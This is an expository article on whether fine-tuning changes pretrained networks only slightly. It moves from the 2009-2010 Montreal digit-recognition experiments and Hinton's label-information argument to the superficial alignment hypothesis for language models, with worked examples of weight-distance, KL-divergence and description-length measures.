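# Fine-tuning as a small change to pretrained weights, from the 2009 experiments to the superficial alignment hypothesis

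## Two training phases, and five ways to call a change small

Pretraining is the first phase of training a neural network and uses large amounts of unlabelled data. Fine-tuning continues training from the resulting weights to adapt the network to a particular use. Researchers have twice claimed, about very different networks, that fine-tuning changes little.

The older claim, which is about where the weights end up, comes from a Montreal group that worked in 2009 and 2010 with small networks that recognised handwritten digits. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) reported in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* that pictures of the weights looked almost the same before and after fine-tuning.

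The newer claim, about language models, is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). According to this hypothesis, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and the training that turns it into an assistant teaches it which format to answer in. They based their argument on how few examples that later training needed, and did not compare weights.

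Whether these are two versions of one finding depends on what "little" means in each case, and it could mean at least five things.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. One common curve, the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any sum z to a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. The symbol θ stands for the full list of weights. A large model has billions of weights, and θ can be pictured as a single point in a space with one dimension per weight.

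Training needs a number for how wrong the network is, and that number is the loss. For networks that output probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists for every weight how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way, over and over:

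θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples. The online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, in its chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, adds a fact that matters later on: among all steps of one fixed short length, the step straight against the gradient lowers the loss the most.

Descent eventually stops at a minimum, a point where no small step lowers the loss. A basin is a region of weight space from which descent ends in the same minimum. Erhan and colleagues imagine the whole space divided into basins, with no overlaps or gaps. In this picture, the starting point of fine-tuning determines which minimum the weights can reach.

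Later authors use "basin" more loosely. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), a basin is a convex region (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it) where the loss is roughly level, and outside which the loss rises. To test whether two trained networks share a basin, researchers measure the loss along the straight line between them and check whether it rises along the way. The line has to be straight because curved paths of low loss join even networks that started from different random weights, as *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) recounts, so finding a curved path would not show that two networks share a basin.

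### Two kinds of pretraining

In the 2000s, researchers pretrained deep networks one layer at a time. They trained the bottom layer alone on unlabeled images, on a task such as restoring an image with some of its pixels blanked out. They then froze that layer, trained the next one in the same way on the frozen layer's outputs, and repeated this up to the top. After pretraining, they added a new output layer and used labeled images to train the whole network to identify digits. Erhan and colleagues date the breakthrough in training deep networks to 2006, when this method appeared.

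A language model trains all its layers at once. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model learns to assign a probability to every possible next token given the previous ones. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because lists of questions also occur on the web.

Fine-tuning gave the digit networks a new task, a new loss and an output layer with untrained weights. But a language model usually starts its first round of fine-tuning with the same next-token loss and output layer it had in pretraining, and only the text is different.

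### What comes after the base model

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict the tokens of good responses to prompts. People or other models write these responses.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, typically first trains a separate model to score responses as people would.

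In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model has no example responses to imitate. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) divides the computing work between a generator, which writes attempts, and a trainer, which updates the weights. A checking program scores each attempt, for instance by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable. Writing the attempts takes most of the time and energy.

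Olmo 3 is a recent model with a public record of every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of more selective data, and an extension to longer documents, all before SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the version with 32 billion weights, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9, including several runs of each post-training stage with different settings.

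The order of the training stages is not fixed. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released stages of several open models. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one line of Olmo 3 went from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT.

The two phases also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training, so an Olmo 3 base model has already had some practice at following instructions and reasoning before post-training starts. How much post-training appears to add therefore depends partly on where the developers chose to divide the phases.

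### Five measures

Write θ0 for the weights before fine-tuning and Δθ = θ − θ0 for the weight change.

The most direct measure is the relative weight distance, ‖Δθ‖/‖θ0‖. The double bars denote the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A value of 5% means the change is a twentieth as long as the original weight vector. The Montreal comparison of pictures by eye was a similar but informal measure.

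A change can also be called small if it alters few weights, or if few independent numbers are needed to specify it. The weights between two layers form a matrix, and the rank of a matrix is the number of independent row patterns needed to build all its rows. A low-rank update (LoRA) restricts the change to the product of two thin matrices, though every entry of the original matrix can still change. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, an unrestricted change has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 change needs 65,536 trained numbers, or 0.4% as many. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put the number of weights LoRA usually trains at under 1% of the model's total.

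One can also ignore the weights and compare outputs. Erhan and colleagues joined all of a network's outputs on the test images into one long vector and treated that vector as the network's position in "function space". Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, took the squared difference between two networks' outputs, averaged it over a sample of inputs, and used the square root as a distance. They found that a few hundred inputs were enough to estimate it to within a few percent. For language models, whose outputs are probabilities, the common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

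D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y)/Q(y)]

Here P and Q are the two models' distributions over the next token or the whole response, and the sum runs over every possible y. The divergence is zero when the distributions agree and grows as Q gives low probability to outputs that P makes likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, so a reported value is hard to interpret without knowing which model was P, as well as which inputs the researchers used.

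The amount of training data is the measure behind the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. Olmo 3, a different model, was pretrained on nearly eight million times as many tokens. The measure is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own training text. A thousand prompts can lead to millions of tokens of attempts, and it is not obvious whether to count the prompts or the tokens.

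The last measure is description length, the fewest bits one would have to send a colleague who already has the base model for them to get the adapted behaviour. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it as the length of the shortest program that reaches a stated score on a task when given access to the base model's weights. The program may contain a weight change, some training examples or just a prompt. No general method can compute this shortest length, so any program that researchers find gives only an upper limit.

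### Why the measures disagree

Let f be one output of the network for one input. For a small weight change,

f(θ0 + Δθ) ≈ f(θ0) + ∇f·Δθ

The last term multiplies the change in each weight by the sensitivity of the output to that weight, and adds up the products. It equals ‖∇f‖ times ‖Δθ‖ times the cosine of the angle between ∇f and Δθ. Of these three factors, the relative weight distance includes only ‖Δθ‖. It leaves out the angle, which can matter most in a space of many dimensions.

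Suppose a single unit has 10,000 inputs, each either +1 or −1, and weights that are each either +0.01 or −0.01, so the weight vector has length 1. If the weighted sum for a particular set of input values is −1, the sigmoid turns it into a probability of 27%. Moving every weight by 0.0005, up where the input is +1 and down where it is −1, raises each of the 10,000 terms in the sum by 0.0005. The sum therefore rises by 5, from −1 to 4, and the probability rises to 98%.

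If every weight moves by the same 0.0005 but each direction is chosen by coin toss, most of the terms cancel. The sum typically shifts by about 0.05, and the probability changes by about one percentage point.

| Measure | Change that suits the input | Random change |
|---|---|---|
| Relative weight distance | 5% | 5% |
| Weights changed | all 10,000 | all 10,000 |
| Typical shift in the weighted sum | 5 | 0.05 |
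| KL divergence, original unit first | 2.4 nats | about 0.0003 nats |

With the altered unit first, the 2.4 becomes 1.2.

A single step of gradient descent on this one example, with a learning rate of about 0.0007, produces exactly the change that suits the input, because the gradient of this unit's weighted sum is the input itself. Training moves the weights in directions that affect the output, and random noise mostly misses those directions. The gap between their effects grows with the number of inputs. With a weight vector of the same length, the same 5% change could shift the sum by only 0.5 for 100 inputs, but by 50 for a million. The formula is only approximate for real networks, which have many layers, but a small relative distance can clearly go with a large change in behaviour.

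The example also shows why the choice of inputs matters. On an unrelated input, the aimed change shifts the altered unit's sum by about 0.05, no more than noise would. A KL divergence measured on one set of prompts may therefore be a poor guide to the divergence on another. There is some evidence of this in language models. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured the divergence between fine-tuned and base models on the new task, and concluded that it determines how much of its earlier skill a model loses. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser link, with a correlation of 0.52 between the divergence and the drop on other tasks, and some cases in which a larger divergence did not go with more forgetting.

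In practice, too, a larger change in weights does not always mean a larger change in outputs. Benjamin and colleagues followed an image classifier through training from random weights. Early on, moving a given distance in weight space changed the outputs more than it did later. For most of training, passes through the data that moved the weights further tended to change the outputs less. These numbers do not carry over to fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained weights, but they are a reason not to infer the size of one change from the size of the other.

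A large change in the weights can also leave the network's outputs unchanged. If the units inside a layer are reordered along with their connections, the network computes exactly the same function, as *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) points out for the filters of an image network. If the weights are independent and centred on zero, a thorough reshuffling produces a relative weight distance of about 140%, but the KL divergence is zero.

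Even two ways of counting bits can differ by a factor of a hundred. Other researchers had compressed the weight change from fine-tuning to about one bit per weight with little loss of performance, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the figure is far too high, because anyone with the base model and the fine-tuning dataset could run the fine-tuning again. The largest such dataset in their experiments came to about 30 million bits, whereas at one bit per weight, the change to a model with 3 billion weights takes 3 billion bits.

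## What moved during fine-tuning in the 2009 and 2010 experiments

The Montreal group described its experiments in two papers. *The Difficulty of Training Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-Training* (2009), a conference paper, reports test errors over many random starts and plots how the networks' outputs moved during training. Erhan and colleagues submitted a journal paper in August 2009 and published it in February 2010. It covers the same ground at greater length and adds pictures comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning.

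### Networks, data and training

Erhan and colleagues pretrained networks in two ways. The first produces a deep belief network, which is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine connects a layer of visible units x (the pixels, for the bottom machine) to a layer of hidden units h, and uses one weight matrix W in both directions:

P(hᵢ = 1 | x) = σ(cᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ)

P(xⱼ = 1 | h) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ Wᵢⱼhᵢ)

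Here b and c are constants that training also adjusts. Training should make the real images probable under the model, but computing the exact gradient takes too much computation, so researchers approximate it with contrastive divergence. The program computes the hidden units from a real image, rebuilds the image from them, and computes the hidden units again from the rebuilt image. Each weight Wᵢⱼ changes in proportion to hᵢxⱼ for the real image minus hᵢxⱼ for the rebuilt one. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues derive this rule in their lecture slides for *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*.

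The second way produces a stacked denoising autoencoder, whose layers learn by restoring damaged inputs. From a copy x̃ with up to 40% of its values wiped out, each layer computes

x̂ = σ(c + Wᵀσ(b + Wx̃))

The loss is −Σ [xⱼ ln x̂ⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) ln(1 − x̂ⱼ)], which is lowest when the restored image matches the original.

Neither method uses labels. For fine-tuning, the researchers added an output layer that gives a probability for each class. Each fine-tuning update used one image.

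The networks had one to five hidden layers of equal width, and the group trained them on three datasets. MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. InfiniteMNIST adds a practically endless supply of new digits, made by randomly bending and stretching the ones in MNIST. Shapeset has 10-by-10 images of triangles and squares, and the task is to tell the two shapes apart.

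On MNIST, pretraining took 50 passes through the images for each layer, and fine-tuning took another 50. On InfiniteMNIST, pretraining took 2.5 million updates and fine-tuning 7.5 million. The comparison networks started from small random weights and got 10 million supervised updates, the same total as the pretrained networks.

A random seed determines a network's starting weights. For most of the MNIST experiments, the group tried many combinations of layer width, learning rate and other settings with 10 seeds each. For each depth, they chose the combination that performed best on held-out images and ran it with 400 more seeds. The pictures of the weights discussed later come from InfiniteMNIST, for which they used a single seed.

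### Test errors, and what the networks could do beforehand

On MNIST, the error of pretrained networks fell steadily as the number of hidden layers went from one to four, then rose at five. Without pretraining, the error rose after two layers, the results varied much more from seed to seed, and the group could not get five-layer networks to train at all.

*Exploring Strategies for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Larochelle, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) reports a related comparison from the same laboratory, using networks with three hidden layers.

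| Source | Hidden layers | Test error without pretraining | Test error with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues | 1 | 1.81% (± 0.07) | 1.41% (± 0.07) |
| Erhan and colleagues | 2 | 1.77% (± 0.10) | 1.37% (± 0.09) |
| Larochelle and colleagues | 3 | 2.40% | 1.20% with Boltzmann machines, 1.41% with autoencoders |

The ± values are standard deviations across seeds. Two-layer networks averaged 137 mistakes on the 10,000 test images with pretraining and 177 without. All the three-layer networks classified almost every training image correctly, so in that experiment pretraining improved accuracy only on new images. The advantage persisted with more training data. On InfiniteMNIST, pretrained networks were still ahead after 10 million updates, which Erhan and colleagues considered perhaps their most surprising result.

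None of these networks could classify digits before fine-tuning, because pretraining used no labels and the output layer was random. Their error was therefore about 90%, the rate for random guessing among ten digits. Supervised training reduced it to under 2% in the one- and two-layer networks, with or without pretraining. The final error was 0.4 percentage points lower with pretraining.

These figures may understate how much pretraining contributed. According to the journal paper, third-layer units seemed to detect whole digits. If one unit responds to fours and another to sevens, fine-tuning may need to do little more than connect each unit to the right label. The output layer can do that, and in the three-layer InfiniteMNIST networks, which had 1,000 units per layer, it held only 10,000 of roughly 2.8 million weights.

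Erhan and colleagues did not report an experiment that froze the pretrained layers and trained only the output layer, so their results do not show how much fine-tuning had to change the hidden layers to reach the final error. A low error with the pretrained layers frozen would have meant that pretraining had already largely separated the digits.

### The pictures of the weights

Erhan and colleagues pretrained and fine-tuned a deep belief network with three hidden layers on InfiniteMNIST. Each first-layer unit has one weight for each of the 784 pixels, so its weights can be drawn as a 28-by-28 image, called a filter. Many of these filters look like detectors for short pen strokes. The group printed the filters of a set of units after pretraining, and below them the filters of the same units after fine-tuning.

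The authors wrote that even 7.5 million supervised updates had not changed the weights significantly, "at least visually", and that the weights had kept their signs. They also observed that fine-tuning changed the first layer least and had more effect on the third.

For the second and third layers, the pictures do not show weights. The inputs to these units are other units, so their weights do not form an image. The group instead searched for the image that each unit responds to most strongly, using a method that Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, had introduced in a technical report that June:

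x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the weighted sum that the unit receives when the network's input is x, and ρ is the average length of the image vectors in the dataset. The search starts from random pixel values, moves them in the direction that raises h(x) fastest, and rescales the image to length ρ after every step. The network's weights stay fixed. In the technical report, Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starts per unit and kept the image with the highest response. Most starts led to roughly the same image.

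The journal paper does not quantify the weight change. It gives no relative weight distance, for the whole network or for any layer, and no count of the weights that kept their signs. The conference paper does not quantify the change either, since it compares errors and outputs rather than weights.

The journal paper does use distances in weight space for another purpose. On Shapeset, the group took networks that had finished training and moved their weights up to 2.5 away in seven random gradient directions. Training error rose along a nearly quadratic curve, which was a little flatter for pretrained networks. The paper does not give the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning, so readers cannot compare that distance with the 2.5 used here.

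Because the finding comes without a number, it depends on what a reader can see in pictures of the filters. Larochelle and colleagues printed similar filters on a scale from black for weights of −3 to white for weights of 3. Suppose 100 weights of about size 1 lie under the pen strokes of a digit, where the pixels have the value 1, and fine-tuning raises each weight by 0.05. No weight changes sign, and with 256 shades of grey, each of those points gets about two shades lighter, so a reader comparing the two pictures would probably see no difference. But the unit's weighted sum for that digit goes up by 5, which is enough to raise its output from 8% to 92%.

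Unchanged signs are also weak evidence that the weights changed little. If fine-tuning had doubled every weight, all the signs would have stayed the same, but the relative weight distance would have been 100%. The doubling would be visible only if both pictures used the same grey scale, and the paper does not give the scale. If each weight had instead grown or shrunk by a random amount of up to half its size, the signs would also have stayed the same, with a relative distance of about 29%.

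The size of the change is even harder to judge from the pictures for the higher layers, because the search holds the length of the image fixed. In the simplest case, a first-layer unit with h(x) = w·x + b, the image of length ρ that maximizes h(x) is ρw/‖w‖, which is the filter rescaled to length ρ. Doubling the weights would leave this image unchanged.

The search also makes it hard to compare layers. A third-layer unit's preferred image depends on the weights of all three layers, so small changes in the first two can add up in that image. The pictures therefore do not establish that the third layer's own weights changed more than the first layer's.

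Erhan and colleagues had already found that pictures of first-layer weights could be misleading. One of their deep belief networks, trained on small patches of natural photographs, looked like a poor model from its first-layer filters, but its second and third layers responded to orderly patterns such as gratings. The journal paper also cautions that a single picture of a higher-layer unit cannot show the whole range of inputs that excite it.

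Still, the pictures are good evidence for the more modest claim that millions of supervised updates did not replace the pretrained features with new ones. The group also drew the filters of a network trained on the same digits from random weights, using only labels. These had little in common with the fine-tuned network's filters, and the patterns in the second and third layers were harder to interpret. The fine-tuned network looked far more like its own pretrained state. Hinton and colleagues likewise told their students that fine-tuning "only modifies the features slightly".

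The printed pictures come from one network, but the authors report similar pictures for MNIST and the same qualitative conclusions with denoising autoencoders. The resemblance is therefore unlikely to be due to one random seed.

### The paths through function space

The pictures follow one network at a time. To compare many networks, the group used their positions in function space, where a mere reordering of hidden units makes no difference. They made the comparison in four steps:

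1. They trained 50 networks with pretraining and 50 without on MNIST. The networks in the main plots had two hidden layers.
2. At successive points in training, they recorded each network's vector of test-image outputs. Ten outputs for each of 10,000 images make 100,000 numbers.
3. They pooled the vectors from both groups and used a program to place them as points on a flat map.
4. They coloured each point by how far training had progressed, so that each network appears as a trail.

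They made one map with t-SNE and another with Isomap. t-SNE turns the distances between the original vectors into probabilities that one point is another's neighbour, with nearly all the probability on nearby points. It calculates probabilities for the points on the map in a similar way, then moves those points until the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is low. Neighbours tend to stay neighbours, but the width of a gap between two clusters on the map means little.

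Isomap links each point to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between any two points as the length of the shortest route along the links. It then arranges the map so that straight-line distances match those lengths as closely as possible. This makes it the better method for showing the overall layout.

On both maps, the pretrained networks occupied a different region from the networks without pretraining throughout training. Hinton and colleagues reproduced the t-SNE map from the conference paper with the comment "No overlap!" On the Isomap map, the pretrained networks' region was also much smaller. Erhan and colleagues concluded that the pretrained networks all looked alike compared with the variety among those without pretraining.

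The pretrained networks kept moving within their region during fine-tuning. On the t-SNE map, the paths of networks with pretraining first moved together, as did the paths of those without it. After about seven passes through the training data, the paths in each group separated into long, thin streaks and did not come close to each other again. This effect was stronger without pretraining. Test error improved little after the seventh pass, so the networks had learned most of the task before their paths separated.

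The paper reports that the pretrained networks became more alike on the Isomap map as training went on. Their trails can still split on the t-SNE map because the two maps emphasise different scales. t-SNE spreads out small differences between close neighbours, while Isomap shows those differences relative to the much larger ones elsewhere.

Neither map shows how far fine-tuning moved the outputs in absolute terms, but a rough estimate is possible. An untrained output layer gives each digit a probability of about 10%, and a confident trained network gives nearly all the probability to one digit. For a single image, the squared distance between them is about 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9. Over 10,000 images, the distance is √9,000, or about 95.

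If two trained two-layer networks, one from each group, make the average 137 and 177 mistakes, they can disagree on at most 314 images. If both are fully confident, each disagreement adds 2 to the squared distance between their outputs, so they are at most √628, or about 25, apart. By this estimate, fine-tuning moved a pretrained network's outputs nearly four times that maximum distance. As a KL divergence, with the fine-tuned network first, the move is about ln 10, or 2.3 nats per image.

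The maps can still separate the two groups, because small differences are enough if they are consistent. The trails may also leave out much of the early movement. Erhan and colleagues describe the plotted points as partially trained networks, and one pass through MNIST already takes tens of thousands of updates.

The fine-tuned network thus appeared to keep its pretrained features, while its answers went from guesses to nearly all correct. It is fair to say that the pretrained networks stayed in the same region compared with the other networks, but this does not mean that their outputs changed little.

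The researchers thought that each network's trail led to a different apparent local minimum, which by their definition would put the networks in different basins. They conceded that this was hard to guarantee, although estimates of the curvature of the loss were consistent with it.

The seeds set the weights before pretraining, so the networks started fine-tuning from different points. To test whether fine-tuning itself leads to one basin or several, the group would have had to fine-tune the same pretrained weights several times, with the training images in a different order each time.

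## Why the weights stayed near their starting point

Erhan and colleagues argued that fine-tuning left the filters looking the same because pretraining puts the weights in a basin that gradient descent cannot leave. Hinton (2006), in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*, had argued that the weights need little change, because pretraining has already built good features and the labels contain too little information to build new ones.

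### How large weights could trap gradient descent

The Montreal account begins with the sigmoid, which is almost straight near zero, where σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. The group drew each starting weight at random between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of inputs to the unit. A first-layer unit has 784 inputs, so its weights start between −0.036 and 0.036. If a digit covers 100 pixels of value 1, the unit's weighted sum is typically within about 0.2 of zero, so its output is between 0.45 and 0.55. Layers of such units compute a nearly linear function of the pixels.

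From there the mechanism has four steps:

1. Updates tend to make the weights larger, in pretraining as well as in supervised training.
2. Larger weights push the sums onto the bent and flat parts of the sigmoid. If the weights in the example grow twentyfold, a typical sum is about 4 in size. The slope of the sigmoid there is about 0.02, compared with 0.25 at zero.
3. The network's function becomes more nonlinear, and its loss surface gets more peaks, troughs and plateaus.
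4. Gradient descent can then reach fewer regions. Early in training, a small disturbance such as a different order of images can carry the weights into a neighbouring basin. Later, the same disturbance no longer can.

A pretrained network has gone through all four steps before training on labeled data begins. Erhan and colleagues compare this to the critical periods psychologists describe in child development, when early experience has effects that later experience cannot undo.

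The third step has the least evidence. The loss curves around finished Shapeset networks were slightly flatter with pretraining, and they were also flatter for deeper networks. They do not show a more rugged surface, although there could be barriers beyond the range they covered.

Even if the weights are stuck in a basin, they may not stay close to where they started, because a basin can be wide. The paper describes the region as "relatively small" without measuring it. Weights can also stay close for simpler reasons. One is that the gradient shrinks as the network learns. The slope of the usual loss with respect to the correct digit's weighted sum is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives to that digit. At p = 0.1, a random guess, the slope has size 0.9, and at p = 0.99 it has size 0.01.

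A network that starts with useful features soon classifies the training images correctly, and after that its gradients are too small to move the weights much, whether or not a barrier also holds them in place. Hinton noticed this when fine-tuning his own digit networks. Most of the computing time went into "almost non-existent gradients" for images that the network already classified confidently. To save time, he used only about one in ten of these images and multiplied their gradients by 10.

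The learning rate also affects how far the weights move. Hinton used a very small one to avoid large changes to the pretrained weights, so they stayed close to their starting point partly by his choice. The Montreal group chose the rate that performed best on held-out images, trying five values from 0.005 to 0.1 on MNIST, so the small change in its networks was not a design goal.

### A prior over basins

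The group also described the account mathematically, as a kind of regularisation. A regulariser steers training towards solutions that work on new examples, usually with a worse fit to the training examples. A common form is a penalty −ln P(θ) added to the loss, where P is a prior, a probability distribution that represents how plausible different weights θ are before any labels are seen.

Suppose the weights must lie in a bounded region, divided into basins R₁, R₂ and so on. Basin R_k has volume v_k. A random start lands in it with probability r_k, and pretraining lands in it with probability π_k. For weights θ inside R_k, the two priors are

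P_random(θ) = r_k / v_k

P_pretrained(θ) = π_k / v_k

Both spread the probability of a basin evenly over its volume. The following example uses invented numbers for three basins with a total volume of 1.

| Basin | v_k | r_k | π_k | Penalty, random start | Penalty, pretrained start | Test error at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 2.0% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.09 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8% |
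| C | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.7 | −2.2 | 1.4% |

If no network ever leaves its basin, the average test error is 1.88% from a random start and 1.44% from a pretrained one. Supervised training is identical in both cases, and only the chances of starting in each basin differ.

Within a basin the penalty is constant, so its gradient is zero and it doesn't move the weights during fine-tuning. It only affects where fine-tuning starts. If pretraining never lands in a basin, π_k is zero and the penalty there is infinite. Erhan and colleagues' shorter 2010 conference paper of the same title describes pretraining as an infinite penalty on everything outside one region.

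This kind of prior should persist even when there are enough data to outweigh an ordinary one. In the example, the pretrained prior favours C over A by 6.1 nats. If A fits the labels better than C by 0.001 nats per image, an ordinary statistical calculation would need about 6,100 images to outweigh the prior. But gradient descent does not compare basins, so if it starts in C and cannot cross the boundary, it stays in C even after ten million images.

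Erhan and colleagues warn that the formalisation is "just an illustration" and not a literal account of how pretraining regularises, since they have no formula for π_k or v_k. By definition, exact gradient descent cannot leave a basin, so the formalisation also assumes the point in dispute, that the weights stay in the basin where they started. The actual updates each used a single image and were noisy, and noise can carry weights over a low barrier, so experiments are needed to show whether that happened.

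### Testing the explanations

The experiments compared three explanations of why pretraining lowers test error. Pretraining might simply give the weights a better range of sizes (conditioning), it might make the training loss easier to minimise (an optimisation effect), or it might act as a regulariser. None of the experiments measured how far the weights moved, so they provide only indirect evidence about the trapping mechanism.

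To test conditioning, the group pretrained networks on MNIST and made separate histograms of the weights and the constants in each layer. They then drew new starting values independently from these histograms and fine-tuned from there. The new weights had the same range of sizes as the pretrained ones but no longer formed the patterns that detected strokes.

| Hidden layers | Small uniform random start | Start resampled from pretrained histograms | Pretrained start |
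|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81% (± 0.07) | 1.94% (± 0.09) | 1.41% (± 0.07) |
| 2 | 1.77% (± 0.10) | 1.69% (± 0.11) | 1.37% (± 0.09) |

With two layers, pretraining lowered the error by 0.40 percentage points, while resampling lowered it by 0.08, a difference the authors call not significant. With one layer, resampling raised the error. The benefit of pretraining therefore comes mostly from how the weights fit together rather than from their sizes.

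The same networks could have provided a direct test of trapping. If large weights hold a network in place, fine-tuning should change large resampled weights almost as little as pretrained ones, even though the resampled weights form no useful features. If pretrained weights change little because they already suit the task, the resampled ones should change much more. The paper reports only the test errors of the resampled networks, not how far their weights moved.

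To test whether pretraining helped through optimisation or regularisation, the group tracked 400 networks with pretraining and 400 without, and plotted test loss against training loss after every pass through MNIST. Better optimisation should lower the training loss, whereas regularisation should lower the test loss at the same training loss and may leave the final training loss higher. The pretrained networks had lower test loss at the same training loss. They reached a lower training loss than the others with one hidden layer, but generally not with two or three.

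The regularisation account does not explain the one-layer result. Erhan and colleagues suggest that each pretrained layer may lose some information about the labels, because pretraining does not require the layer to keep it. A deeper network would lose more, making the training labels harder to fit. In three-layer networks, pretraining more layers did raise the final training error while improving results on new images.

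An earlier experiment had suggested that pretraining helped optimisation. In 2007, Bengio and colleagues reported that pretrained networks reached lower training error than networks without pretraining when the top layer had only 20 units, too few to memorise the training set. But Bengio's team had stopped training when performance on held-out images stopped improving. When Erhan and colleagues repeated the experiment without stopping early, the pretrained networks ended with higher training error and lower test error. Early stopping had probably cut off the networks without pretraining before they reached their minima.

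The effect of layer size also supported the regularisation explanation. The group trained networks with 25 to 800 units per layer and found that pretraining helped large networks but harmed small ones. A small network is already limited in what it can fit, so a further constraint does more harm than good. Another explanation is that pretraining learns features for whatever varies most in the images, such as slant or thickness, which may leave little room in a layer of 25 units for the variations that distinguish the digits.

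Standard regularisers did not match the effect of pretraining. An L1 penalty adds a multiple of Σ|θᵢ| to the loss and an L2 penalty adds a multiple of Σθᵢ², so both pull weights towards zero throughout training. On MNIST, a small penalty could help a network without pretraining a little, but far less than pretraining did. On InfiniteMNIST, the best penalty was zero.

The experiment most relevant to the trapping mechanism varied the training examples. The group made ten versions of a sequence of 10 million InfiniteMNIST images, each with a different random first million and the same remaining nine million. They trained a one-hidden-layer network on each version and measured how much the outputs on a fixed test set varied across the ten networks. They then repeated this, varying the second million instead, and so on through the sequence.

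Early images affected the final outputs more than most later ones did. If the loss surface had a single basin, their influence should have faded over millions of later updates, so this result favours the idea that early training has a lasting effect. Changing the first labelled images affected pretrained networks less than networks without pretraining, as one would expect if pretraining had already determined which basin they were in.

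The last images also had a strong influence, because the learning rate stayed constant and no later updates had diluted their effect. Basins do not explain this influence. The experiment measured outputs, not weights, and covered only networks with one hidden layer. It shows that early training has lasting effects, but a boundary that the weights cannot cross is only one possible cause.

### The result with unlimited data

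Regularisers normally matter less as the amount of data grows, because the additional examples rule out bad solutions. The best L1 and L2 penalties on InfiniteMNIST followed this pattern. But the advantage of pretraining persisted on the same data, which complicated the explanation that pretraining acts as a regulariser.

A second measurement was even harder to explain as regularisation. After training one-layer networks on the 10 million images, the group computed the error on those same images in their original order. Networks with and without pretraining did best on recent images and about as well on the earliest ones as on new images. The pretrained network had the lower error throughout, including on the images it had just seen. One would expect a regulariser to make the fit to recent training images somewhat worse, as pretraining had tended to do on ordinary MNIST with two or more layers.

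The two explanations are also harder to tell apart in this setting. When every image is new, each update follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the error on new images in general, so lowering the training loss and improving performance on new images are the same task. The pretrained networks did better at this task, which is an optimisation effect by the group's own definition.

Erhan and colleagues explained the advantage of pretraining by the starting point it provides, without choosing between regularisation and optimisation. With few images, many minima fit the training set about equally well, and pretraining leads to one that works better on new images, so the advantage looks like regularisation. With unlimited images, a minimum that works better on new images also has a lower training loss, so the same advantage looks like optimisation. They call this explanation a "somewhat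 more nuanced interpretation" in the abstract of the conference paper.

This reading explains why the advantage persisted if the networks without pretraining were stuck in worse basins. However, slow progress could produce the same curves over 10 million updates. Three-layer networks without pretraining did worse than one-layer ones even with unlimited data, which the group took as a sign that deep networks are hard to optimise. To tell a trapped network from a slow one, the group would have had to train for much longer or measure the loss along paths between the solutions found with and without pretraining.

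### How much the labels can teach

Hinton's explanation does not require the weights to be trapped. It rests on how much information a labelled image provides about the right answer, which is at most the logarithm of the number of classes. For ten digits this is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the 60,000 labels of MNIST carry at most

60,000 × 3.32 ≈ 199,000 bits

The network that Hinton fine-tuned had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units between its 784 pixels and 10 outputs. Leaving out the constants, it had

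784 × 500 + 500 × 500 + 500 × 2,000 + 2,000 × 10 = 1,662,000 weights

That leaves about 0.12 bits of label information per weight. An image of 784 black or white pixels can carry up to 784 bits, or 236 times as much as its label. The actual amount is far lower because neighbouring pixels tend to match, but the images still contain much more information than the labels. Hinton concluded that the features should come mainly from the images.

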